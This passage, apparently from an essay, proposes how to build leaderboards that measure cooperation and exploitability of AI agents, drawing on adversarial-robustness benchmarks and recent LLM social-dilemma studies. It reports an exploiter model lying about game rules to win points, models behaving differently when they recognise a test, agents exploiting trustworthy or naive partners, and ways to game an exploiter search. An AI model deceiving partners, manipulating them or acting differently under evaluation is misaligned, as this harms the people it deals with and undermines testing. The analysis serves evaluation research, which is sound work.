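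|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by the designers | 47.0% | 68.7% | 52.4% |
| Gradient attack, ordinary loss | 44.8% | 71.4% | 40.0% |
| Gradient attack, ratio of scores | 44.3% | 37.5% | 32.3% |
| FAB | 44.8% | 39.0% | 79.3% |
| Square Attack | 53.1% | 66.9% | 20.4% |
| Average of the four attacks | 46.7% | 53.7% | 43.0% |
| AutoAttack | 44.0% | 36.5% | 18.5% |

No single attack is best against all three defences. FAB failed completely against k-Winners-Take-All, while the attack with the ordinary loss looked useless against the second defence. AutoAttack gives a lower accuracy than any of its component attacks because different attacks succeed on different images. For all but one of 49 models without random components, it gave a lower accuracy than the designers had reported, and for 13 of them the difference was more than 10 points.

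Croce and colleagues also got the idea for their warning flag from the last defence. Square Attack uses less information about the network than the gradient attacks do, so it shouldn't beat them by 12 points. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by over 0.2 points more than the gradient attacks did. For k-Winners-Take-All, just running Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one lowered accuracy to 7.4%.

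Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test rather than the ultimate attack. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the de facto standard but describes any test at a single budget as brittle, and recommends looking at accuracy over a range of budgets.

### What went wrong with DEEPSEC

The row of averages in the table above isn't part of AutoAttack. By that average, adversarial interpolation training scores 7 points above the method of Mądry and colleagues, but under the combined attack it scores almost 8 points below. The average doesn't measure how accurate a model would be against an attacker, who can choose the attack that works.

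DEEPSEC, a 2019 platform for comparing attacks and defences, averaged its scores over attacks. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* (Carlini, 2019) found that it even averaged over different perturbation sets. A score of 60% then means that an attacker who picks a perturbation set at random, and then an attack at random, will fail 60% of the time. DEEPSEC also generated its adversarial images against an undefended network and tested the defended networks on those same images, so no defence faced an attack designed for it.

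Some of DEEPSEC's results could not have come from a working attack. On handwritten digits, attackers who could change each pixel by up to 0.6 of its range succeeded less often than attackers limited to 0.2. DEEPSEC also calculated success rates over different sets of pictures, which made one attack look stronger than an improved version of itself. The original attack's 39% was about 52 of the 134 pictures that had fooled the undefended network, while the improved version's 16.3% was 163 of all 1,000 pictures. DEEPSEC gave no error bars either. When Carlini ran its version of the fast gradient sign method 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, enough to reorder many of the entries.

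RobustBench avoids the main errors by attacking each model directly, counting the worst result for each image and keeping a separate list for each perturbation set. People who compare agents can easily repeat DEEPSEC's mistakes. Testing every agent with an exploiter trained against only one of them is a useful extra check but a poor main test. Averaging an agent's results over several exploiters hides the exploiter that does best against it.

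### Entry rules for agents

RobustBench excludes classifiers whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, classifiers that use randomness, and classifiers that run an optimisation loop, which is a new search for each picture before the classifier answers. Each of these features can make standard attacks fail without making the classifier robust. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rules bias the leaderboard towards certain defences, but they prefer trustworthy scores to a longer list. They intend to lift the rules once a reliable standard test exists.

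These rules would exclude nearly every agent of interest. A language model usually picks its words at random from a probability distribution. Its input is text, which can't change by a tiny amount, so the model has no ordinary gradient with respect to it. Many models also reason at length before each move, which makes them at least as awkward to attack as an optimisation loop would. An agent in a repeated game also has to keep a record of the match, whereas a classifier treats every picture separately. Even a simple program that plays tit-for-tat but randomly forgives a tenth of defections would break the rule on randomness, although its random forgiveness ends feuds.

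Randomness is less of an obstacle than the rule suggests. Croce and Hein tested six randomised classifiers and found them all less robust than reported. For three of them, the gradient attacks averaged 20 gradient computations at every step. For the other three, randomness had so little influence that the attacks worked without averaging. An exploiter that learns by reinforcement doesn't need the agent's gradients. The agent's randomness adds noise to the exploiter's search and its reasoning adds computation, but neither makes the search meaningless.

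An exploitability score is meaningless if the agent changes during the search for exploiters. An agent leaderboard therefore needs different entry rules from a leaderboard in adversarial machine learning, though they serve the same purpose. The entrant should fix the model version, prompt, sampling settings and reasoning limit, and the agent's memory should be empty at the start of every match. The operator must also be able to run the agent as often as the search requires, and to run it again when somebody invents a better exploiter.

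That last condition takes a lot of computation. If each exploiter trains for 100,000 matches averaging ten rounds, the agent makes a million moves against it. With ten starting points, and separate exploiters for profit and for harm, the agent makes 20 million moves. If it writes 500 words of reasoning before each move, it writes 10 billion words for one entry. A leaderboard could run a smaller search on every entry and the full search only on agents that do well, as long as it labels which search produced each result. If a company withdraws an old model version, nobody can test it against later exploiters, so its entry should carry a date and a mark like the one for unverified classifiers.

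The standard search can follow AutoAttack in combining methods that fail for different reasons, such as scripted partners, exploiters trained from scratch and language models that try to talk the agent into concessions. AutoAttack saves time by skipping images that an earlier attack has already got misclassified, since further attacks on them can't change the result. The search can't do the same, because when one exploiter gains 0.5 points a round, another may still find a way to gain 1.5. Every exploiter therefore has to play every scenario.

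The warning flag used in adversarial machine learning needs almost no change here. If a scripted partner earns more than an exploiter trained against the agent, the exploiter's training has probably failed. The gap that triggers the flag has to exceed the sampling noise, which is much larger for matches than for AutoAttack on a fixed set of images.

### Melting Pot, Concordia and CoopEval

Existing benchmarks of cooperation cover parts of this design. The Melting Pot suite tests whether learning agents can cope with strangers. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) describes each test scenario as combining a game world in which the agents have already trained with a background population of players they have never met. The agents usually face a mixture of these strangers and familiar partners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) reports roughly 85 such scenarios.

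Testing agents with unfamiliar background players guards against rewarding those that cooperate only with their own copies. But nobody trained these players against the agent being tested, so a good score is a kind of clean accuracy. The 2021 paper also predicts that later versions will include stronger background players as learning methods improve. This keeps the test from becoming outdated, but an agent's average over the new players isn't comparable with another agent's average over the old ones, so the organizers have to number each panel of players and retest earlier entries.

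The Concordia contest, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, shifted the focus to language models in social dilemmas played out in natural language. A contest gives many teams a reason to build agents for the same task, but it has a closing date. Croce and colleagues criticise two contests for robust classifiers, held in 2017 and 2018, because they could identify only the best defences at the time.

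*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models from 2024 and 2025 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other games. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a price from 2 to 5 dollars, and the one who names the lower price takes 2 dollars from the other. In the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. In the Public Goods Game, three players decide whether to contribute to a common pot. The prompts tell every model to maximise its own points.

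With no further rules, the recent models nearly always defected. Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four mechanisms, which are changes to the rules that can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players:

- Repetition: the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round.
- Reputation: players meet new partners each round and see what those partners did before.
- Mediation: players may hand their decision to a third party, whose plan everyone knows in advance.
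- Contracts: players may agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

The models themselves propose the mediators and contracts and vote on them. In theory, each mechanism can sustain full cooperation, although reputation may require information about partners' earlier partners too. In practice they differed widely. In the next table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column simulates selection, in which models that score well become more common over 1,000 steps:

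| Mechanism | Average with all six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | not measured |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | not measured |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The high figures after selection are encouraging because they show that cooperation can survive when users switch to whichever model earns the most. But selection could only choose among six general-purpose models, none trained to exploit the others. Tewolde and colleagues leave purpose-built agents to future work. Tewolde's later article, *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, lists deceptive and exploitative opponents among the tests in progress. It also calls the ranking of mechanisms a starting point, since *CoopEval* tried only one or two versions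 of each.

A cooperation column should report the joint payoff rather than the agent's own. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. In these games the players' total is highest when everyone cooperates, and contracts only move points between players, so a model can average more than 1 only if its partners get less than their share. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice in this setting. Ranking the two models by their own payoffs would therefore put the less cooperative one first.

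### Scores that depend on who enters

Tewolde and colleagues state that in games like these, an agent's performance cannot be measured independently of the other agents it plays. In the Public Goods Game with contracts, for instance, Qwen3-30B was second-best when all six models were equally common and second-worst after selection had changed how common each model was.

A small tournament shows how far this can go. Suppose always-cooperate, always-defect and tit-for-tat enter an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs and a continuation probability of 0.9. Each plays every entrant, including a copy of itself. Then somebody enters a second tit-for-tat. The scores are average points per round:

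| Agent | Three entrants | With a second tit-for-tat | Exploiter's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 2.47 | 2.20 | 0.1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.30 | 2.48 | 0 |
| Always-cooperate | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2 |

One new entrant moves always-defect from first place to last, even though the original agents have not changed. A company could improve its agent's rank in the same way by entering several partners that treat it well. *CoopEval* also reports deviation ratings, which are meant to stay the same when someone enters a copy of an existing agent. This would prevent manipulation with exact copies, but a slightly different partner still counts as new.

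The exploiter's gain in the last column doesn't depend on the other entrants, since its reference strategy is fixed. The published figure should change only when somebody finds a better exploiter, which raises it. For example, an entry of 0 for tit-for-two-tats would become 1.05 once a volunteer submitted the alternating partner. The operator has to repeat the volunteer's matches before updating the figure, so that a lucky run doesn't become a permanent record.

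This makes comparisons between entries less fair. Volunteers will probably attack famous agents more often than obscure ones, and an agent that nobody has attacked keeps its flattering score. RobustBench has the same problem, since many of its entries show the same AutoAttack result in both columns. The operator can reduce this imbalance by training every successful new type of exploiter against all entries, and by publishing how much compute was used to search for exploits against each entry.

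### Public panels, familiar games and recognised tests

Once a test is public, designers can fit their systems to it, even unintentionally. Croce and colleagues invite outside attacks partly because new defences may adapt to AutoAttack, as the apparent gains from MeanSparse illustrate. They also worry that researchers may fit new attacks to particular models, since for years people tested attacks mainly on the same two defended models.

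A public panel of partners is even easier to fit. An agent could cooperate with anything that behaves like a listed partner and exploit everyone else. To prevent this, the operator can keep the current partners secret, publish the method for generating them, and release them when a new panel replaces them. A developer could still enter many versions and keep the best. If 20 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 0.05 points, the highest score will be about 0.09 points too high on average. The operator can address this by limiting entries or basing the final score on fresh matches.

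Tuning an agent to the panel doesn't help it against an exploiter that starts training only after the agent is frozen. But a designer could still learn to defeat the standard search for exploiters, for example by building an agent that gives them too little reward to learn from. Keeping the panel secret therefore protects the cooperation score, but the exploitability score needs outside exploiters.

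Another difficulty is that language models may already know the games. In *CoopEval*, they did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is because the game is simple or so common in the models' training data. In the Traveler's Dilemma and the Public Goods Game, three of the six models often defected in the first round even when the match would probably continue.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* goes further and argues that another round of Prisoner's Dilemma experiments is unlikely to help. Its objections are these:

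- Simple games tell us little about complex situations, but in complex ones it is hard to separate willingness to cooperate from general reasoning ability.
- Models react to the wording of a scenario as well as its payoffs, and they have probably read about the classic games.
- A model that is bad at pursuing its own interests may cooperate by accident, which gives false reassurance.
- Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, and a stylised game looks very different from ordinary use.

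The foundation would rather measure separate properties, such as whether an agent keeps commitments, whether it can judge a partner's trustworthiness, and how exploitable it is. It accepts simulated dilemmas for checking predictions about agents whose properties are already known, but not as the basis for evaluating agents.

*CoopEval* weakens the objection about accidental cooperation, at least for the recent models it tested. They defected in single rounds and cooperated much more when a mechanism made cooperation in their interest, and their written reasons mostly concerned their own payoff. The evidence on wording, however, supports the objection. In follow-up experiments that Tewolde describes, researchers told models how similar they were to their partner. Reported similarity generally raised cooperation, but it made little difference whether the number came from a meaningful comparison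 or was arbitrary.

The objection that the games are too simple applies more to the cooperation score than to the exploitability score. If a partner can take an agent's points in a game with two moves, the agent has a real weakness in that game, and the developer can look for it elsewhere. A good cooperation score in the same game is much weaker evidence of how the agent would negotiate a contract. Carlini and colleagues defend the pixel budget on similar grounds. The argument is weaker for language models, because an agent that concedes in an abstract game might refuse to when the story mentions its owner's money.

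An ordinary image classifier computes the same function whether or not it is being tested, but a language model that detects signs of a test may change its behaviour. It may be more generous than usual, which raises its cooperation score, or more guarded, which lowers the gain an exploiter can find. Searching longer for exploiters won't correct either error. The operator can present the same payoffs as an abstract game and as an ordinary business task, count how often the model writes that it is being tested, and publish the difference in behaviour. A small difference is only weak reassurance, because the model may recognise both versions as tests or may not write that it has recognised one.

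These objections are good reasons to use several kinds of game and to check whether the scores predict what happens in richer settings. A common test is still worth having, because separate teams with private tests would face the same problems and their results would be harder to compare.

### A set of columns for agents

RobustBench can rank by robust accuracy alone, but ranking agents by exploitability alone would put always-defect near the top. An agent leaderboard should let readers sort by either cooperation or exploitability, and it should mark the agents on the frontier. The table below shows a proposed set of columns, filled in for tit-for-two-tats. The standard search in this example uses two scripted partners and trained exploiters without memory, so it misses the alternating partner that a volunteer later submits. The warning flag stays off despite this miss because the trained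 exploiters did better than the scripted partners. The absence of a warning is therefore only weak evidence that the search was thorough.

| Column | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Agent, version and settings | Tit-for-two-tats, memory empty at the start of each match |
| Game | Payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, continuation probability 0.9, no messages |
| Joint payoff per round with each panel partner | Always-cooperate 6, tit-for-tat 6 (panel 1) |
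| Joint payoff per round with a copy | 6 |
| Joint payoff of the matched baseline | None, since the agent had no training |
| Exploiter's gain, standard search | 3.37 − 3 = 0.37 |
| Exploiter's gain, best known | 4.05 − 3 = 1.05, from a partner that alternates |
| Agent's loss to a harm-seeker | 0.19 |
| Search effort and warning flag | Ten starting points, no flag |
| Trained on these games or partners | No |
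| Change in cooperation when the game is disguised | 0, since the agent reads only moves |
| Who ran the test, and whether others can repeat it | Leaderboard operator, code public |

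## Checking published cooperation results

Most published results on cooperative agents come from separate studies, each with its own games and partners. Readers can still check each result for the same six things: who the partners were, what an exploiter could know and do, whether anyone trained an exploiter against the agent, how the researchers checked that training, which baseline they used, and how much the results varied between training runs.

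*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* covers more of this list than most papers do. Its researchers trained copies of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, to cooperate in two-player games without becoming easy to exploit.

### Ten coins and two hidden hands

In Trust-and-Split, one of the games, two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each player privately holds rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends the other a message, then both state at the same time how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they get coins in proportion to their requests. Each player then sees the other's hand and request, so they can catch a lie before the next round.

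Two honest players who give all the coins to whoever has the winning hand get 100 and 0 points, or 50 each on average. Two players who always ask for all ten coins get five each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. A player can guarantee itself an average of 27.5 by always asking for ten, so an agent that averages 27.5 has a loss of zero.

The researchers trained three kinds of agent. Agents that learned to maximise their own points became defectors. Agents that learned to maximise the total for both players became cooperators. The third kind learned by a method called Advantage Alignment, which changes how much credit a move gets during training. An advantage is the amount by which a result beats the average of comparable games. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens a move in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A. Advantage Alignment adds a second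 term:

credit = A + β · γ · B · H

B is the partner's advantage in the same round. H is the sum of the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting more. β sets the strength of the term, and γ is a discount factor. Suppose β is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, and cooperating now would lose the agent 0.5 points and gain the partner 2. If the previous round went 1 point better than usual for the agent, H is 0.9 and the credit is −0.5 + 0.81 = 0.31, so training makes the agent more likely to cooperate. If it went 1 point worse, the credit is −1.31 and training makes the agent less likely to cooperate. The agent therefore learns to return good and bad treatment, much as tit-for-tat does. It needs the partner's points only during training.

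The results are in average points per round:

| Agent | With a copy of itself | Against defectors | Agent's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 49.9 | 17.5 | 10.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 1.3 |
| Defectors | 27.5 | 27.5 | 0 |

Compared with the cooperators, the Advantage Alignment agents score 8.3 fewer points a round with their copies (49.9 − 41.6) and lose 8.7 fewer points a round against defectors (26.2 − 17.5). If an agent's partners were all either copies or defectors, Advantage Alignment would be the better choice only when at least 49% were defectors.

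### What the averages hide

Two of the eight training runs failed and produced greedy agents. If those two averaged 27.5 points with their copies, as defectors do, the other six averaged

(8 × 41.6 − 2 × 27.5) ÷ 6 = 46.3

The loss in cooperation is then 3.6 points for a successful run and 22.4 for a failed one. This split would produce a standard deviation close to the reported 8.5 points. The failed runs also make the method look slightly more robust, because a greedy agent loses nothing to a defector. Without the failed runs, the loss to defectors would be about 1.7 points instead of 1.3. A developer can test finished agents and discard the greedy ones, so the figures for the six successful runs describe the agents better. The failure rate of two in eight still matters to anyone who wants to use the method.

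Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce the original Advantage Alignment, which uses small networks instead of language models, in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, but none of their six runs passed. The published code didn't cover that experiment, so they had to rebuild the method, and errors in their reconstruction may have caused the failures.

An honest player that asks for all ten coins with the winning hand and none with the losing hand would average 25 points a round against a defector, because it would get half the coins, worth 50 points, when it wins and nothing when it loses. That is 2.5 points below the guaranteed payoff, whereas the trained cooperators' 17.5 points are 10 below it. Most of their loss therefore comes from playing badly with strangers, perhaps because they had trained only with each other. The successful Advantage Alignment agents score less than 1 point more than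 the honest player against defectors.

Trust-and-Split is a mild dilemma. For honest players, its four payoffs are 52.5, 50, 27.5 and 25, so a player who defects against a cooperator gains only 2.5 points. Lying can do more damage, because a player that believed every false claim about its partner's hand would never ask for coins and would get 0.

A second game, Split No-Comm, gives better evidence that the Advantage Alignment agents' retaliation protects them. Two players divide three kinds of item without exchanging messages, and each can see what the items are worth to the other. The cooperators follow a fixed rule instead of being trained, so bad play doesn't affect their score. Two cooperators would earn 127.5 points each, and one earns 68.3 against a defector. Defecting against a cooperator earns 14.2 points more than cooperating with it. The Advantage Alignment agents earn 109.8 with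 their copies and 82.0 against defectors, close to the guaranteed payoff of 82.5. Compared with the cooperators, they earn 17.7 points less when paired with each other and 13.7 points more against defectors.

Neither comparison uses a matched baseline, because the cooperators' scores show what agents can achieve when they don't have to resist exploitation. The researchers also trained the same model with β set to zero, which removes the Advantage Alignment term and changes nothing else. That model earned 29.0 points when it played Trust-and-Split with its copy, little more than a defector earns. The untrained model seems to score about 27, judging by a version of the training that barely changed it. By this measure, training for robustness made the model more cooperative.

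### An exploiter that said scissors beat rock

The researchers then froze several agents and trained new exploiters against them in Trust-and-Split. Each exploiter was another copy of the small Qwen model, rewarded only for its own points. One learned to profit from GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, partly by misstating the rules. When it held scissors and its partner held rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock, so the partner should ask for fewer coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this, and its written reasoning dealt with arithmetic rather than whether the exploiter was honest. An exploiter also learned to profit from OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano, but only after about 150 training steps. Both target models ran at low reasoning effort, so they might do better at a higher setting.

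Exploiters trained against the Advantage Alignment agents learned to cooperate. The two successes make this result more convincing because they show that the same training can find an exploit, even one that depends on lying. They are a harder test of the training than beating an agent that always cooperates.

The search was still limited, because all the exploiters started from the same small model and learned only through play, without access to the agent's weights, and none was trained to harm the agent. The paper plots the exploiters' rewards as curves but doesn't state how much they gained. Its curve for Advantage Alignment averages over all eight agents, including the two greedy ones, to which cooperation is the wrong response.

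The researchers could also have used the fixed match length as a check. An exploiter that can count the ten rounds should defect against a tit-for-tat agent in the last one, so an exploiter that cooperates to the end hasn't found the best response. In Trust-and-Split, defecting in the last round gains only about 2.5 points, or 0.25 points a round averaged over the match, which would be hard to see on a curve. A game with a stronger temptation to defect would make the check more useful.

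### Three studies without a trained exploiter

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The share of cooperative moves ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested how five small open models respond to generous and extortionate partners, to a partner's reputation and to life in a group. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three models write strategies as computer programs and ran them in groups of up to 256. The table sets the three beside the study of Advantage Alignment:

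| | *Learning Robust Social Strategies* | Affonso | Jung and colleagues | Willis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | Copies, cooperators, defectors | Scripts for all models, other models for 16 of them | Four scripts in the two-player test | Programs by the same model, or by all three |
| What a partner knows | Past play and messages | Past play | Past play | How many players cooperated in each round |
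| Exploiter | Trained against the frozen agent | Fixed scripts | Fixed scripts | Programs written in advance from a selfish prompt |
| Check on the search | Same training beat two other models | No search | No search | No search |
| Baseline | Cooperators, and training without the key term | None | Same models without a reminder about the long run | Groups without selfish programs |
| Repetition | Eight training runs | Five matches per pairing, or one | 50 matches per script | 200 draws per mixture of programs |

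### Comparing models that met different partners

The two models at the ends of Affonso's range faced different partners. GPT-5 Nano was among 16 mostly cheaper models that played each other, themselves and a set of scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 was among nine more expensive models that played only the scripts, once each. Part of the gap between 1.5% and 71.5% could therefore come from the difference in partners.

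The study's figures for how models react to the previous round help to separate the two causes. GPT-5 Nano cooperated in 2.1% of rounds after its partner had cooperated and 1.0% after its partner had defected, so it would rarely cooperate with anyone. The comparison between Claude Opus 4.6 and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 is less secure. Their overall rates are 71.5% and 39.8%, and Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training makes its more capable models more cooperative. But Opus's partners had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds and Haiku's in only 50%. Opus cooperated 92.8% of the time after cooperation and 4.5% after defection. With Haiku's mix of partners' moves, it would have cooperated in

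0.50 × 92.8% + 0.50 × 4.5% = 49%

of rounds after the first, compared with 37% for Haiku. The gap in those rounds shrinks from 32 percentage points to 12. This correction probably goes too far, because partners such as tit-for-tat cooperate more with a model that cooperates, so Opus had earned some of its better treatment.

Comparisons within the cheaper group are fairer. Cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. A company that replaces one of these models with its successor should therefore test cooperation again.

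The same reaction rates give a rough idea of exploitability, although nobody trained an exploiter. Suppose that a model looks only at its partner's last move and starts as if the partner had just cooperated. With the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs and a continuation probability of 0.9, we can calculate the best response as we did for tit-for-tat. The last two columns are points per round:

| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Best response | Constant cooperator earns | Best response earns |
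|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | cooperate every round | 2.78 | 2.78 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | alternate | 2.02 | 2.20 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50.7% | 22.8% | defect every round | 1.52 | 2.02 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | defect every round | 0.43 | 1.86 |

GPT-4o Mini and DeepSeek R1 look similar when ranked by cooperation, at 50.3% and 36.6%, but the estimate suggests that they can be exploited in different ways. It also suggests that the most cooperative model in the study is the hardest of the four to exploit. Both results still need testing, because the rates pool ten different games and a real model may respond to more than the previous round.

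Each match in this study lasts ten rounds, and the prompt includes this number. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of ninth rounds and in none of the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of the tenth. Affonso describes only cooperation that continues into the last round as robust to exploitation at the end of a game. This is right for the partner, who can trust such an agent to the end. But the agent's owner is still exposed to exploitation, because a partner that defects in the last round gets 5 points instead of 3 whenever the agent cooperates.

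### Scripts, programs and personas

Jung and colleagues tested models against four scripted partners from the family that Press and Dyson described. Two were extortionate and two were generous, meaning they let the model outscore them. Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before it answers, cooperated 53 percentage points more often with the generous scripts than with the extortionate ones. For Olmo-3-7B-Think, another reasoning model, the difference was 2 points. Llama-3.1-8B, which doesn't reason at length, cooperated 28 points more often after its partner had betrayed it than after mutual cooperation.

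Such a test can expose an agent that doesn't defend itself, but a large difference isn't always a success. A fixed extortionate script doesn't adapt, so the models that resisted it ended up near mutual defection, with low scores on both sides.

A scripted opponent can also badly understate how exploitable a passive agent is. Against an agent that always cooperates, the extortion strategy with a factor of 3 earns 3.73 points a round, while constant defection earns 5. The extortion strategy is designed for opponents that resist, so it defects less than it could and understates exploitability most for agents that don't resist.

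The study's baseline also needs checking. Jung and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt, a reminder that the best move for a single round may not give the highest total. In their summary table, the difference for reasoning models rises from 29 to 80 points. But the 29 is an average over three models, and the 80 is for Qwen3-8B alone, which started at 53. Comparing Qwen3-8B with and without the reminder gives an improvement of 27 points instead of 51, which is still large for one sentence. A published score for cooperation or exploitability therefore applies to a model together with its prompt.

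Willis and colleagues used either a selfish or a collective prompt to ask each model for a strategy in ordinary language, then had the model turn it into code. They collected 9,216 programs for three games. In one of these, the Public Goods Game, each player keeps 1 point or contributes it, and the game doubles the contributions and shares them equally. A contributor gets back half a point of its own contribution in a group of four, but about 0.03 in a group of 64. The players see only how many others contributed, so they can't punish a free-rider without hurting everyone else.

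The researchers measured how the total payoff changes as selfish programs replace collective ones, and simulated users who copy the choices of more successful users. In larger groups, the simulated users mostly ended up with selfish programs and low payoffs. This is evidence about what can happen when many people choose agents for themselves, which no test of a single pair of agents can provide. The results are weaker evidence about exploitability, because the models wrote the selfish programs without seeing the collective ones.

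The design would make a proper search unusually easy. A player has two possible moves in each of 20 rounds, so there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sequences. If the other programs in a small group don't use randomness, a computer can try every sequence against them and find the exact best response. The researchers have already done comparable work for a different purpose, running every program through all 5,461 histories that can arise in the first seven rounds with three other players.

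Negotiation tests often use a fixed hostile persona, meaning a language model prompted to bluff, bully or lie. If the persona takes money from an agent, the agent has a real weakness. If it fails, the agent may be strong, but the model may also have played its part badly. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* prompted a model to play tit-for-tat, and the model did so in the Prisoner's Dilemma but couldn't cooperate robustly in the two games of dividing items. A model that can't follow a prompt to reciprocate may not follow a prompt to exploit either. The persona may also fail because it is limited to the tricks its author thought of. Few authors would think of claiming that scissors beat rock, a trick that an exploiter found by trial and error. Trial and error also helped the attackers in the manipulation tests of Jain and colleagues.

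A study with fixed personas can improve its evidence with little extra work by giving the hostile model the transcripts of its failures and having it rewrite its own prompt before the next match. This is less thorough than training an exploiter, but the hostile model at least adapts to the agent.

### What the agent takes from others

An agent can score well on both cooperation and exploitability and still exploit weaker partners. DUOS, the learning method of Lee and colleagues, cooperates with a copy of itself in 93% of rounds of the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, and exploiters trained against it gain little. But when it plays a naive learner, DUOS earns 3.96 points a round and the learner earns 0.90, less than the learner could have guaranteed itself by always defecting.

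After each match, the naive learner receives DUOS's exact strategy and shifts its own towards whatever would have earned more against it. It wrongly assumes that DUOS will stay the same. DUOS keeps changing in ways that make cooperation look like an improvement to the learner, and by the last of 50 matches DUOS averages 4.39 points a round. Lee and colleagues checked this by giving the learner DUOS's final strategy from the start and holding it fixed. The learner then cooperated in only 14% of rounds by the end, and DUOS averaged 1.42 points over all the matches. A tester who froze the agent's current strategy instead of its learning rule would therefore have missed almost all of the exploitation.

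Nothing in the usual pair of numbers discourages this. DUOS trained to maximise its own points, and naive learners made up two-fifths of its training mix in the first stage and a quarter in the second. Results for other methods with the same learner show that it could have been treated better. LOLA-OM is an older method that takes account of how its opponent is about to learn, and Reciprocator tries to reward and punish its partner for past treatment:

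| Agent | Agent earns | Naive learner earns | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 3.96 | 0.90 | 4.86 |
| M-FOS | 3.88 | 1.08 | 4.96 |
| LOLA-OM | 2.90 | 2.60 | 5.50 |
| Reciprocator | 1.08 | 1.93 | 3.01 |

Joint payoff shows only part of the problem. DUOS and the learner together get 81% of the 6 points available, and LOLA-OM and the learner get 92%. But the learner's own payoff is almost three times as high with LOLA-OM as with DUOS.

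A third number could measure this directly. It would be what a weaker partner earns with a named reference agent, minus what it earns with the agent under test. A weaker partner earns 2.60 points a round with LOLA-OM and 0.90 with DUOS, so with LOLA-OM as the reference, the figure for DUOS is 1.70. Clean and robust accuracy have no counterpart to this number, because harm to a classifier's attacker is not a concern. But an agent's partners may be people or other people's assistants, and avoiding losses to them is part of the reason for wanting cooperative agents.

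Exploitation of this kind may also be fairly common. Gemini 3 Pro's defections in the last round take points from any partner still cooperating. Jung and colleagues found that when reasoning models believed nobody would learn of their choice, they sometimes defected more against a partner with the best possible reputation than against a partner with a slightly worse one. The effect was small, but it suggests that some models exploit a partner's trustworthiness.

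The Advantage Alignment agents show why the third number should be reported separately for each training run. When paired with the trained cooperators in Trust-and-Split, they averaged 44.9 points and the cooperators 37.1, and the paper describes them as partly exploitative. But if the agents from the two failed runs treated cooperators as ordinary defectors do, taking 50.6 points and leaving 17.5, then the other six agents averaged 43.0 and their partners 43.6, which isn't exploitation. In Split No-Comm, the same calculation gives 131 points for the six agents and 114 for the cooperators, who would get 127.5 with each other, so even the successful agents seem to take advantage of partners that never retaliate.

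There are good arguments against adding a third number. It needs another zero point, and the choice matters as much as it did for exploitability. If we compare the naive learner's 0.90 points with its guaranteed payoff of 1, it lost only 0.10 by playing DUOS. Lee and colleagues note that naive learners often end up defecting against each other, so the learner might have done little better against other naive learners. The number also depends on a panel of weak partners, and a developer could train an agent to avoid exploiting the partners on the panel. Always-cooperate would get an excellent score, as would any agent that gives its points away.

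Some owners will object to the aim itself. A company that pays for a negotiating agent may want it to get the best price from a careless supplier. It may argue that protecting the supplier is the job of the supplier's own agent, and that if every agent had low exploitability, there would be nobody left to exploit. This argument is reasonable in a market of well-tested agents, but less convincing when one side is a person or an untested old model.

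Most of these objections are to ranking by the third number, not to publishing it. A report can list what each side earned with each weak partner and let readers choose their own zero point. This takes no extra search for exploiters. The panel should include at least one partner that learns between matches, because DUOS can exploit a partner in this way only if the partner learns.
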